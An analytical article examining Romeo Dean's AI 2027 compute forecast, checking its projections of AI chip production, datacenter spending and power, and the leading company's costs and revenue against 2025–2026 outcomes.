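# Romeo Dean's AI 2027 projections of AI spending, revenue and datacenter power

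## April 2025: the forecast and its world totals for spending and power

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the US nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes how artificial intelligence could develop between mid-2025 and the end of 2027. By then, the AI systems in the story surpass humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it for general readers. The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that stands for whichever real developer is ahead, and its Chinese rival DeepCent.

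The AI Futures Project's *Research* page lists five supplements to the AI 2027 story, covering computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, the goals of AI systems, and security. Dean wrote the one on computing power. According to the project's *About Us* page, he was then completing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard and specialized in forecasting AI chip production. He has since graduated and is still a researcher at the AI Futures Project.

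*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) begins with how many AI chips the world will make and gives yearly world totals for spending and power alongside. It then estimates who will own and use the chips and what the leading company, OpenBrain, will do with its share. The last part, "Industry Metrics", uses these results and the world totals to estimate OpenBrain's spending on computing, its revenue and how much power it needs.

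### Units and terms

Dean measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same processing performance. A chip 2.5 times as fast as the H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, counts as 2.5 H100e. Chips less than about a quarter as efficient as the H100 do not count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the same unit. The unit is a better guide to capacity for training models than for running them, because running a model depends more on how fast a chip can move data to and from memory.

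A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts. Here it measures peak power, the most that a datacenter or group of datacenters can draw at once, rather than the energy used over a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* equates 1.9 GW with the demand of roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Gigawatts can't be converted to H100e at a single rate, because chips differ in efficiency. For example, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 projection that draws heavily on Dean's, puts China at about 5% of world computing in H100e but 11.5% in gigawatts.

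Capital expenditure (capex) is the money a company spends in a year on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Dean's "AI datacenter spending" is the world's total spending in a year on AI computing hardware and the datacenters that house it. Compute cost is what one AI company pays in a year for the computing it uses. Companies such as OpenAI rent most of their computing. If Microsoft buys a chip in 2025 and rents it to OpenAI, the purchase counts toward datacenter spending immediately, while the rent adds to OpenAI's compute cost gradually. Adding the two figures would therefore count the chip twice.

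Annualized revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, it is well above the company's revenue for the year. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the scenario's late-2025 revenue forecast as $18B annualized, while Dean forecasts $14B for 2025 as a whole.

A modal forecast follows the single most likely course of events. It can be faster or slower than the median, the date by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened, and for *AI 2027* it was faster. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) puts Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence in 2028 and Lifland's in 2031 when *AI 2027* was published. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, says the authors kept the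 story on 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and because changing it would have been inconvenient.

### Chip supply and spending

Dean starts from a world stock of 10M H100e in March 2025 and expects 100M by December 2027, growth of about 2.25x a year. That rate combines yearly gains of 1.35x in performance per unit of chip area and 1.65x in the area of AI chips produced. The 1.65x reflects the two production steps he expects to run short, advanced packaging (which joins processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory. He assumes raw capacity in both doubles every year, then divides by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. He expects no wafer constraint before 2028, since AI chips took at most 3% of the relevant lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023. Early evidence roughly supports his projected stock. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI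 Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the capacity sold to date at more than 15M H100e, against Dean's 18M for the end of 2025.

The main results of his supply model, year by year, are these:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced (H100e) | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock (H100e) | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Cost per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
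| AI datacenter spending | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Datacenter power per H100e | 1,300 W | 1,000 W | 750 W | 700 W | 550 W |
| Total AI datacenter power | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The stock is mostly a running sum of yearly production. Dean assumes that about 2M H100e existed before 2023 and that a chip stays useful for roughly four years, so the totals for 2024 to 2026 are slightly below the previous stock plus the year's production. For 2027, his total is 40M plus 60M, with no chips retired.

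The cost per H100e covers the chip, servers and networking, and it agrees with the prices Dean gives elsewhere for single chips. He puts an H100 at $40,000 and its successor, the B200, at $50,000. The B200 has 2.5 times the H100's performance, so it costs $20,000 per H100e, which is his figure for 2026. He expects a high-end chip from the next generation, Rubin, to cost $100,000. At six times the H100's performance, it would cost about $16,700 per H100e, close to the $15,000 he uses for 2027.

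Multiplying production by unit cost should then give the year's hardware bill. For 2027, 60M H100e at $15,000 comes to $900B, and Dean lists $1T. The two do not conflict, because his unit cost excludes cooling, power equipment and the rest of the datacenter, while his spending total includes them. The remaining $100B is therefore what he implicitly allows for infrastructure. Running the same calculation for every year shows how unsteady that allowance is:

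| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production × cost per H100e | $100B | $200B | $275B | $500B | $900B |
| Listed spending | $110B | $270B | $400B | $600B | $1T |
| Remainder for infrastructure | $10B | $70B | $125B | $100B | $100B |
| Remainder as a share of hardware | 10% | 35% | 45% | 20% | 11% |

The pattern looks even stranger next to the power figures. Dean's forecast adds 6 GW of datacenters in 2025 and leaves $125B to build them, about $21B per gigawatt. It adds 14 GW in 2026 with $100B, or $7B per gigawatt, and 33 GW in 2027 with another $100B, or $3B per gigawatt. Builders put up datacenters before the chips arrive, which would shift some of the cost to earlier years, but not enough to explain this drop. More likely, Dean filled the spending row with round estimates and did not derive them from the rows above.

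This matters most for the 2027 total of $1T. If infrastructure that year cost as much per gigawatt as the 2026 figures imply, the total would be a little over $1.1T. At the 2025 rate, it would be nearly $1.6T. The 2024 figure is also approximate. In a footnote on that year's chip production, Dean uses $230B for global spending on AI infrastructure, $40B less than in his table.

### From chips to gigawatts

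The power forecast is based on three generations of Nvidia chips. Performance is given in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), counting each multiplication or addition as one operation. Wattage is the peak power draw per chip at the datacenter level.

| Chip | Peak use | Performance (FLOP/s) | Peak power | Performance per watt (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | 2023–2024 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1,000 W | 1.0 |
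| B100/B200 | 2025–2026 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1,700 W | 1.47 |
| Rubin (R100/R200) | 2027–2028 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | about 3,300 W | 1.81 |

The last column is performance divided by power. The B200 does 2.5 times the work of an H100 and uses 1.7 times the power, so its value is 2.5 / 1.7 = 1.47. For Rubin, Dean instead assumed a 25% efficiency gain over the B200, partly because TSMC would make the chip with a newer process, and calculated the wattage from that. Nvidia announced more details of Rubin before the forecast came out, but he had not yet incorporated them.

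The inverse of the ratio is the power needed for one H100e, which is 1,000 W with H100s, 680 W with B200s and 550 W with Rubin. These values nearly match his yearly figures of 1,000 W for 2024, 700 W for 2026 and 550 W for 2027. His figure for 2023 is higher, at 1,300 W, because many of the chips sold that year were older, less efficient A100s.

Dean projects 62 GW for 2027, whereas multiplying 100M H100e by 550 W gives 55 GW. The totals differ because the 550 W figure applies only to chips added that year, and 40M H100e of older hardware is still running. Adding 33 GW for the 60M new H100e to his 29 GW for the end of 2026 gives 62 GW. The same method works for earlier years after subtracting some retired chips.

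By the yardstick above, 62 GW would supply close to 50 million American homes. In his summary Dean rounds the figure to 60 GW and places 50 GW of it in the United States, which he calls around 3.5% of a projected US power capacity of 1,350 GW. (The division gives 3.7%.)

The *AI 2027* scenario's box of key metrics for 2026 lists global AI capex of $1T and AI power of 38 GW, while Dean projects $600B and 29 GW. The capex figures differ because the box defines capex as the cost of ownership of all active computing, a stock built up over several years. Dean's hardware bills for 2023 to 2026 total $1.08T, which is reasonably consistent with the box's $1T. The gap in power has no such explanation and looks like an inconsistency. Dean's 29 GW follows from his chip figures, so it is the better number to compare with actual outcomes.

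### Server spending in 2025

For 2025, Dean also made an estimate from company budgets. He took 2024 spending on AI servers from figures by the research firm Omdia, reported in the Financial Times, and calculated its share of each company's total spending. He then raised that share for 2025 and applied it to the budget the company had announced. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, he used an announced figure for servers.

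| | Announced for 2025 | AI server share, 2024 | AI server share, 2025 | AI servers, 2025 | H100e gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80B | 55% | 70% | $56B | 2.4M |
| Amazon | $100B | 33% | 48% | $48B | 2.2M |
| Google | $75B | 42% | 58% | $44B | 2.2M |
| Meta | $65B | 50% | 54% | $35B | 1.6M |
| xAI | – | – | – | $30B | 1.3M |

Together the five spend $213B on AI servers, twice the $107B of 2024. The higher shares are Dean's own judgment. With the 2024 shares unchanged, the total would be about $171B.

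Dean treats Microsoft's $80B as a budget for calendar year 2025, but it was for the company's 2025 fiscal year, which, as Fortune (2025) noted that January, ended in June. Half of that fiscal year fell in 2024, and because spending was rising quickly, a budget for the calendar year would probably have been larger.

The company estimates are also hard to reconcile with the world table. The five companies gain 9.7M H100e, which leaves only 1.3M of the year's 11M for Oracle, the smaller cloud companies, China and everyone else. By Dean's figures, those other buyers took about a third of production in 2024. The five also spend $213B of the $275B hardware bill, or about $22,000 per H100e, which leaves the others paying nearly $48,000 per H100e. Either world production in 2025 had to be higher than 11M or the five had to get fewer chips for their money.

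### How reliable Dean considers the forecast

All of these figures are point estimates. Dean labels "Industry Metrics", like the part on chip supply, as uncertain but "an informed forecast based on public information". Only the part on how the leading company divides up its computing gets a lower grade, as a best guess. His summary is more cautious, describing the parts on chip supply and ownership as relatively independent of the scenario, and the later parts, including "Industry Metrics", as "far more conditional on the rapid AI capabilities progression" in the story. The label reflects the evidence available in early 2025, but the forecast of OpenBrain's 2027 revenue also depends heavily on what happens after that.

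The world totals come from the part of the compute forecast that depends less on the group's other predictions about AI. Europe 2031 reuses the forecast on the assumption that it does not presuppose those predictions, which is largely right for 2025 and 2026. AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, because it mostly extends existing trends.

The 2027 forecast depends more on AI progress than the forecasts for earlier years. Dean raises the efficiency of that year's chips from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, mainly because he expects AI companies to automate some chip design. Without that increase, production would be 55M H100e instead of 60M, and hardware spending would be about $75B lower. The forecast depends even more on demand. Dean models what factories can make and assumes that someone will pay $1T in a single year to buy and house the output.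 He expects the money to come from AI developers whose models bring in tens of billions of dollars a year.

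## April 2025: the leading company's costs, revenue and power, and China's

OpenBrain is the largest of these developers. Dean projects its computing costs and revenue, starting from OpenAI's reported figures for 2023 and 2024. If Google or Meta led instead, the projections would cover only the AI part of that company. The last row below is a simple subtraction, and the other rows are Dean's figures.

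| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1B | $4B | $14B | $45B | $140B |
| Growth in revenue | – | 300% | 250% | 221% | 211% |
| Compute cost | $1.8B | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| Growth in compute cost | – | 233% | 166% | 150% | 150% |
| Revenue minus compute cost | −$0.8B | −$2B | −$2B | $5B | $40B |

### Compute cost

The New York Times reported that OpenAI expected computing costs of $5.4B in 2024. Dean cites that figure but enters $6B in his table, which matches an estimate he posted on LessWrong under the username romeo. There he took OpenAI's total costs of $8.7B from a New York Times article and inferred that about $6B went to computing. At $2.50 an hour per GPU, $6B would rent an average of 274,000 H100s over a year.

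In Dean's projection, OpenBrain's computing grows 3.4x a year, because the world's stock grows 2.25x and OpenBrain's share of it about 1.5x. The bill grows more slowly because chips deliver more performance per dollar each year. Dean writes that he divides by 1.5 to account for this, which would give 2.3x a year, but his stated result is 2.4x, which fits a divisor of 1.4. He explains the lower divisor in a footnote, where he expects performance per dollar to improve about 1.5x a year at first but only 1.2x in 2027, when competition for chips pushes up prices, for an average of about 1.4x over the three years.

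Growth of 2.4x a year would turn $6B into $83B by 2027. The table reaches $100B because it uses 2.7x for 2025 and 2.5x for each of the next two years. Dean also mistakenly describes OpenAI's past growth as 11x to 22x a year. He estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 cost $100M and assumes this was 20–40% of the year's computing bill, which makes the whole bill $250M to $500M. The rise to $5.4B is then 11x to 22x over two years, or 3.3x to 4.6x a year. His forecast is therefore a moderate slowdown from the earlier trend.

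A larger discrepancy comes from another table in the same document, on how OpenBrain divides up its computing. It has its own row for spending, and its four quarters of 2027 ($20B, $25B, $30B and $45B) add up to $120B. Dividing each version of the bill by the average amount of computing in use gives the price OpenBrain pays for one H100e for a year:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
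| Average computing in use (H100e) | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 10.75M |
| Compute cost, "Industry Metrics" | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| Price per H100e per year | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 |
| Compute cost, usage table | $5.4B | $12.5B | $30B | $120B |
| Price per H100e per year | $21,600 | $12,500 | $7,500 | $11,200 |

In the first version, the price falls quickly and then levels off, roughly as Dean predicts in his footnote. In the second, it rises by half in 2027, although he expects chips to become slightly cheaper for their performance that year, so $100B is the better figure.

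### Revenue

Dean bases the revenue forecast on two data points, OpenAI's revenue of $1B in 2023 and about $4B in 2024. Revenue quadrupled over that year, and he uses his own judgment to lower the yearly multiple to 3.5, then 3.2, then 3.1. He expects growth to stay this fast because customers will pay high prices for AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own, almost like remote employees.

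For support he points to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which co-wrote parts of *AI 2027*. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* asks how OpenAI could reach $100B in annualized revenue by the middle of 2027. One of its arguments is historical: the record time for a company to grow to $100B has been falling by 40% per decade. Dean's summary of the work counts from $1B of revenue and finds that a four-year climb would be the fastest ever, but on trend. The other argument is a breakdown by product:

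| Annualized revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8B | $14.5B | 3.8x |
| Business software | $2.3B | $17.4B | 7.6x |
| Agents | $0.5B | $62.6B | 125x |
| Total | $6.6B | $94.5B | 14.3x |

The accompanying text gives the total as $99B, but the rows add up to $94.5B. Either way, about two thirds ($62.6B) comes from agents, which barely existed as a business in early 2025. FutureSearch expects them to work as assistants, customer service staff, analysts, software engineers and researchers. An AI company could charge a large part of a worker's salary for an agent that replaces the worker, and the customer would still save money. At $2,000 a month each, $62.6B would pay for about 2.6 million agents for a year.

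This breakdown starts from $100B and works backwards, so it is evidence that the figure is possible, not that it is likely. In May 2025, FutureSearch (2025), whose work Dean cites, made an ordinary forecast of OpenAI's revenue, with a central estimate of $39B for mid-2027 and an 80% interval of $11B to $70B. FutureSearch therefore considered $100B improbable for OpenAI at the time. Its central estimate proved too low, since by autumn 2026 it put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $50B.

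Even annualized revenue of $100B by mid-2027 is too low to match the $140B in Dean's table for that year. When revenue triples every year, the annualized figure at mid-year is close to the year's total, so $100B in mid-2027 means about $105B for the year. Dean's forecast also puts the leading company at an annualized $50B at the end of 2026, while his yearly totals imply about $75B by then. The AI Futures Project's scenario gives OpenBrain $35B of revenue in 2026, $10B less than Dean does. These lower figures are consistent with each other and imply revenue of roughly $110B in 2027.

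### Revenue against spending

Dean compares revenue with compute cost but does not model how anyone would finance the gap. In his table, revenue overtakes compute cost in 2026. The scenario instead gives revenue of $35B that year, which is less than the $40B compute cost in both the table and the scenario. On the lower revenue path, 2027 revenue exceeds a compute cost of $100B by about $10B but falls short of a compute cost of $120B.

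Besides computing, OpenBrain pays 20,000 people $100 an hour to record themselves doing long tasks, which costs $4B a year in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Dean estimates that computing made up $6B of OpenAI's $8.7B in costs in 2024. At that ratio, OpenBrain's total costs would be $58B in 2026 and $145B in 2027, slightly more than its revenue even on the high path. Computing's share of costs would probably rise, since a company's payroll need not grow as fast as its computing.

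Dean also expects the leading company, OpenBrain, to start building its own datacenters in late 2026. It spends about $90B on 6% of the world's computing, which matches 6M H100e at his 2027 price of $15,000 each. He does not explain how this purchase relates to the $100B compute cost. If the compute cost includes only a quarter of the purchase, as it would if the cost were spread over a four-year chip life, OpenBrain needs nearly $70B more in cash by the end of 2027. The $40B surplus would not cover this, so the company would have to borrow or sell shares.

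The same issue is larger for the industry as a whole. A rough calculation, which is not Dean's, spreads each year's AI datacenter spending evenly over the four years he expects a chip to last. The cost that falls on 2027 is then a quarter of everything spent from 2024 to 2027:

($270B + $400B + $600B + $1,000B) / 4 ≈ $570B

OpenBrain's $140B is about a quarter of the $570B. The company uses about 15% of the world's computing on average over 2027, and 15% of $570B is $85B. It can therefore pay for its own share, and the $100B compute cost looks reasonable. Everyone else who uses AI chips has to pay the remaining $485B or so.

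The $570B figure is a rough estimate. It is too high because buildings and power equipment last longer than four years. The 2027 purchases also arrive throughout the year, so counting only half a year of their cost, and adding the last half-year of the 2023 purchases, lowers the figure to about $460B. Electricity, staff and interest would raise it again. Much of the computing also earns money outside the AI companies' sales. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to choose the content and advertisements people see. Although the calculation spreads the cost over four years, buyers still have to pay the full $1T in 2027. Dean expects Microsoft, Google and Amazon to own 18% of the world's computing each by then, so over half would belong to three companies with large profits from other businesses.

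### Objections on revenue and funding

A week after *AI 2027* appeared, Randaly (2025) called the $140B implausible in *Comments on "AI 2027"*. OpenAI did not expect to pass $125B until 2029. FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, but the actual number was 20 million. Randaly also thought that FutureSearch had assumed a near-monopoly on agents for OpenAI, even though selling to large companies is very different from signing up consumers.

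Dean replied that the forecast was modal rather than median. If AI agents became as capable and reliable as in the story, he thought $140B was "potentially on the conservative side", and he pointed to Microsoft's office software segment as an existing business of around $100B a year. He also rejected the comparison with OpenAI's own forecast, because OpenBrain's revenue represents roughly the highest revenue among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI business, xAI and others. He did not think the forecast required a monopoly. He agreed with doubts about $140B as a median forecast that did not assume the story's capabilities.

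Randaly answered that the objection already assumed those capabilities. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months in the scenario, and large companies often take longer than that to make a major software purchase. The people who choose the software may not use it and often care about things other than its quality. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly better AI leads to sales. Dean is right about the maximum, because the highest of several uncertain revenues tends to exceed the revenue of any company picked in advance. But he extrapolated from OpenAI alone, so his table contains no separate allowance for this. He also conceded that the company with the best AI might not have the most revenue.

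Randaly's objection on funding began with OpenAI's 2024 accounts. OpenAI had about $4B in revenue and spent $2B running models for customers and, by Randaly's estimate, nearly $1B on hosting, marketing and staff outside research. Those costs came to 75% of revenue, compared with 18–42% at large software companies such as Meta, Oracle and Microsoft. OpenAI also owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, which left 5% for research. At that rate, revenue of $140B would leave $7B for research, while Dean's usage table implies about $95B of computing for training and research in 2027.

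The two can differ this much only because Dean's figures imply a steep fall in the cost of serving customers relative to revenue. In 2024, serving customers costs $1.8B, which is 33% of the $5.4B computing bill and 45% of revenue. In 2027 it costs about $20B, which is between 13% and 20% of each quarter's computing bill and 14% of revenue. By his account, the computing that serves customers grows about 27x, from 75,000 to 2M H100e, while revenue grows 35x and the price of computing roughly halves. Dean never argues for this fall directly, but OpenBrain could not afford its research without it.

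Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, gave some reason to expect it. He argued that a company can change the cost of running a model by a factor of two with hardly any visible effect on quality, so the 2024 ratio was a poor guide. Randaly agreed that this would apply if AI progress slowed, but doubted that it would help profits much, since competition could force prices down along with costs.

Randaly expected investors to balk in any case. If OpenAI's research spending grew 2.6x a year, it would reach $183B in 2028, more than the $155B that venture capital funds worldwide put into business software in 2024. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought that AI close to human level would bring in both revenue and investment. Randaly replied that investors want profit and that most of OpenAI's investors did not believe such AI was near. This objection is serious for the projections after 2027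 but weaker for 2027 itself, because OpenBrain can rent most of its computing from companies that already make large profits.

### OpenBrain's power

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's network of US datacenter campuses has 2.5M H100e and draws 2 GW of power in late 2025. The network has cost $100B so far, or $40,000 per H100e, compared with Dean's 2025 price of $25,000. Buildings, fiber links between campuses and older chips bought at higher prices would explain part of the difference. The fleet is also larger than the 1.6M H100e (9% of 18M) that Dean gives the leading company for the training run from July 2025 to February 2026.

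The scenario puts OpenBrain at 6 GW by the end of 2026, with active computing worth $200B. Dean projects about 10 GW for December 2027. This follows from his other numbers, since OpenBrain then uses 15–20M of the world's 100M H100e, and 15–20% of the world's 62 GW is 9 to 12 GW. The 6 GW for 2026 looks too high, as does the scenario's world total of 38 GW. OpenBrain's share of that total is 16%, and 16% of Dean's world total of 29 GW is 4.6 GW. On his figures, OpenBrain would have to more than double its power supply in 2027.

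Nesov questioned whether a company could build that fast. Nvidia planned to follow Rubin about a year later with Rubin Ultra, which would put twice as many processor dies on each chip and twice as many chips in each rack. A buyer would have good reason to wait for it, and Nesov called 4 GW of the first Rubin chips "a bit sudden". At Dean's 3,300 W and $100,000 per chip, 4 GW would run about 1.2 million chips costing $120B, excluding the cost of buildings. Dean, commenting as romeo, agreed and added that he had written the forecast before he knew of the Rubin Ultra plans. He defended the build on the grounds that, in the story, OpenBrain urgently needs computing to run experiments and automated researchers once AI systems speed up AI research. The power forecast for 2027 therefore depends on that acceleration as well as on chip supply.

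OpenBrain's 10 GW is about 0.75% of projected US power capacity. The share used by all American AI datacenters rises from 2.5% in the scenario's 2026 to 3.7% with Dean's 50 GW. US capacity grows by only 70 GW over the forecast, from 1.28 TW in early 2025 to 1.35 TW. American AI demand grows by at least 41 GW, close to 60% of the new capacity. This minimum assumes that every AI datacenter in the world at the end of 2024 was in the United States.

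Expressing datacenter demand as a share of capacity also makes it look small. Capacity is what all power plants could produce at full output, but solar panels produce nothing at night, wind varies, and some gas plants run only when demand peaks. AI datacenters run day and night. If US plants produce 40% of their capacity on average, average generation is 540 GW, and datacenters drawing a constant 50 GW would use 9% of it. If the datacenters averaged 80% of their peak draw, they would use 7%, still twice their share of capacity.

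### China and DeepCent

Dean estimates that China used 14% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2024. He counts everything owned by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, plus half of the computing outside the United States and China, much of which is in Malaysia and Singapore. He expects the share to stay at around 12–13% through 2027. By then, he expects 90% of China's computing to be used for developing advanced AI, up from a starting point that he gives as 20% in one passage and 40% in another.

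In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has China at 3M H100e, twice as much as a year earlier. The 1.5M added in between comes from three sources:

| Source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C, made in China | 2M | 800,000 |
| Nvidia GB300, smuggled | 60,000 | 450,000 |
| Nvidia chips imported legally, such as the H20 | about 1M | 250,000 |

Smuggled chips make up 2% of China's new chips but provide 30% of its new computing power, because each GB300 counts as 7.5 H100e and each 910C as only 0.4. Without them, China would end the year with about 2.55M H100e, or 10% of the world total instead of 12%. The forecast for China therefore depends on weak enforcement of US export controls as well as Huawei's production.

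In the story, the Chinese government then concentrates this computing by creating a development zone for DeepCent at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sending more than 80% of new chips there. By February 2027 the site has 2M H100e, or 40% of China's AI computing, and draws 2 GW. OpenBrain still has twice as much computing as DeepCent. The site needs 1,000 W per H100e, which is Dean's figure for the H100 generation. More than a year earlier, OpenBrain's network needed 800 W per H100e.

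Dean projects neither revenue nor compute cost for DeepCent. Power could become a harder problem than funding. The AI Futures Project expects the Tianwan site to hold 70% of China's AI computing by December 2027. If China has 13% of Dean's world total, the site would hold about 9M H100e. It would need 5 GW if all its chips were as efficient as Rubin, and 9 GW if they were no more efficient than those it had in February.

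## 2025 and 2026: spending and revenue against the forecast

In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5x means they moved half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300B when the scenario was published in April 2025. The scenario's leading company reaches $500B in June, two months after publication, while OpenAI was worth $500B as of October, six months after publication. Going by those dates, OpenAI's valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace.

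Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, with a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing, which grew mostly on pace. They prefer the lower figure because they consider computing less central to AI progress than the other categories. Dean's forecast is mainly about computing, so the 65% understates how well it did. The possible exception to computing's growth on pace was the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had yet used substantially more computing on one model than OpenAI did on GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

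OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20B, slightly above the $18B predicted in AI 2027. Understanding AI's *It still doesn't look like there's an AI bubble* puts the company's revenue for all of 2025 at about $13B, close to Dean's forecast of $14B. AI's contribution to AI research was well behind the scenario. Dean had tied his revenue forecast to fast progress in capabilities, but revenue kept pace with the forecast in 2025 even though not all of that progress occurred.

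Most other forecasters expected far less revenue. In an AI Digest survey of 421 people about how AI would develop in 2025, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16B. The outcome was $30.4B. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not sceptics about AI. Epoch AI traces part of the error to the survey's starting figure of $4.7B, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure was $6.4B. But many respondents assumed that revenue would grow 2x to 3x, and it grew 4.8x. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2B.

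### Revenue in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, so it is the company to compare with OpenBrain. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9B at the end of 2025 to $30B in early April and $47B in May, according to company statements that Willison (2026) collected. It reached $65B by the end of July, passing the scenario's year-end figure of $55B at least five months early.

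OpenAI was above $40B by August. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies at $105B combined that month, 3.5 times their total at the start of the year. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd counted $100B by July. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected $90B by the end of the year.

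The two companies then diverged. Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $81B as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic calculates this by multiplying 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscription fees by 12. OpenAI ended November at about $50B, the same as two months earlier, and its revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below its projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In September, Mills (2026) had reported a figure near $70B for OpenAI in *Scoop*. That is hard to reconcile with the third-quarter revenue OpenAI gave investors, which was $10B, or $40B annualized, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

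Dean's $45B is revenue for the whole of 2026, so it should be compared with full-year revenue rather than annualized figures. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2B in the first nine months, including $17B in the third quarter, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If it only holds its October pace, the last quarter will add about $20B, bringing the year to $53B. OpenAI's revenue for the year should be roughly $34B, which is about a quarter below Dean's forecast but close to the lower figure of $35B in the *AI 2027* story itself. The OpenAI estimate assumes $5B in the first quarter and $12.5B in the last, in line with its annualized revenue at the start and end of the year. It also assumes about $7B in the second quarter, since third-quarter revenue was up nearly 50%.

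Part of Anthropic's lead over the forecast comes from accounting. When customers buy its models through a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the platform's fee as a cost, while OpenAI counts only what it receives. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) reports that such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and estimates that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's annualized revenue by 20–40%. The true reduction is probably less than 20%, since even that figure would mean that the platforms keep about 40% of what customers pay through them.

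Dean based his forecast on OpenAI's accounts, so the adjusted figures are the fairer test. A 20% cut would put Anthropic's revenue at $65B annualized, still well above $55B, but at about $43B for the year, just under Dean's $45B. Its 2026 revenue is therefore between slightly below his forecast and nearly a fifth above it. Another 5–7% of this year's revenue came from customers who Anthropic later found were breaking its usage rules and is now cutting off.

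Valuations are still below those in the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which the leading company is worth $2.5T by the end of 2026. Anthropic began trading on November 19 and closed its first day at $1.28T. Some investors had talked of $2T a few weeks earlier, Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* during a sell-off in AI shares. The scenario values its leading company at 45 times annualized revenue, while Anthropic's first-day valuation was about 16 times its annualized revenue.

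Compute costs have been higher than Dean forecast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50B on computing in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, which implies about $17B for 2025. Dean forecast $16B for 2025 and $40B for 2026. His OpenBrain earns $1.13 for each dollar it spends on computing in 2026, while OpenAI is on course for about $0.70. Anthropic earned $1.70 per dollar of compute spending in the third quarter, according to FutureSearch.

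### Capital spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210B on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the full year is $220B at Amazon, $195–205B at Google, $170B at Microsoft and $135–145B at Meta. The total of $720–740B, up from about $640B in January, exceeds the $600B Dean projected for the whole world.

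The same growth figures imply that the four companies spent about $114B in the third quarter of 2025, after $250B in all of 2024. Both numbers are consistent with a 2025 total of $400B to $450B. Dean projected $400B. The companies have given no dollar figures for 2027, only phrases such as "increase significantly" (Google) and "meaningfully more" (Amazon). Fitzgerald thinks the four will likely spend $1T that year. 王 (2026) reports an industry expectation of $1.3T in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

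Unlike Dean's figures for AI datacenter spending, these company capex totals include a lot of spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51B of the company's $79B capex in the third quarter, and much of the rest went to its retail business. The cloud division also buys ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

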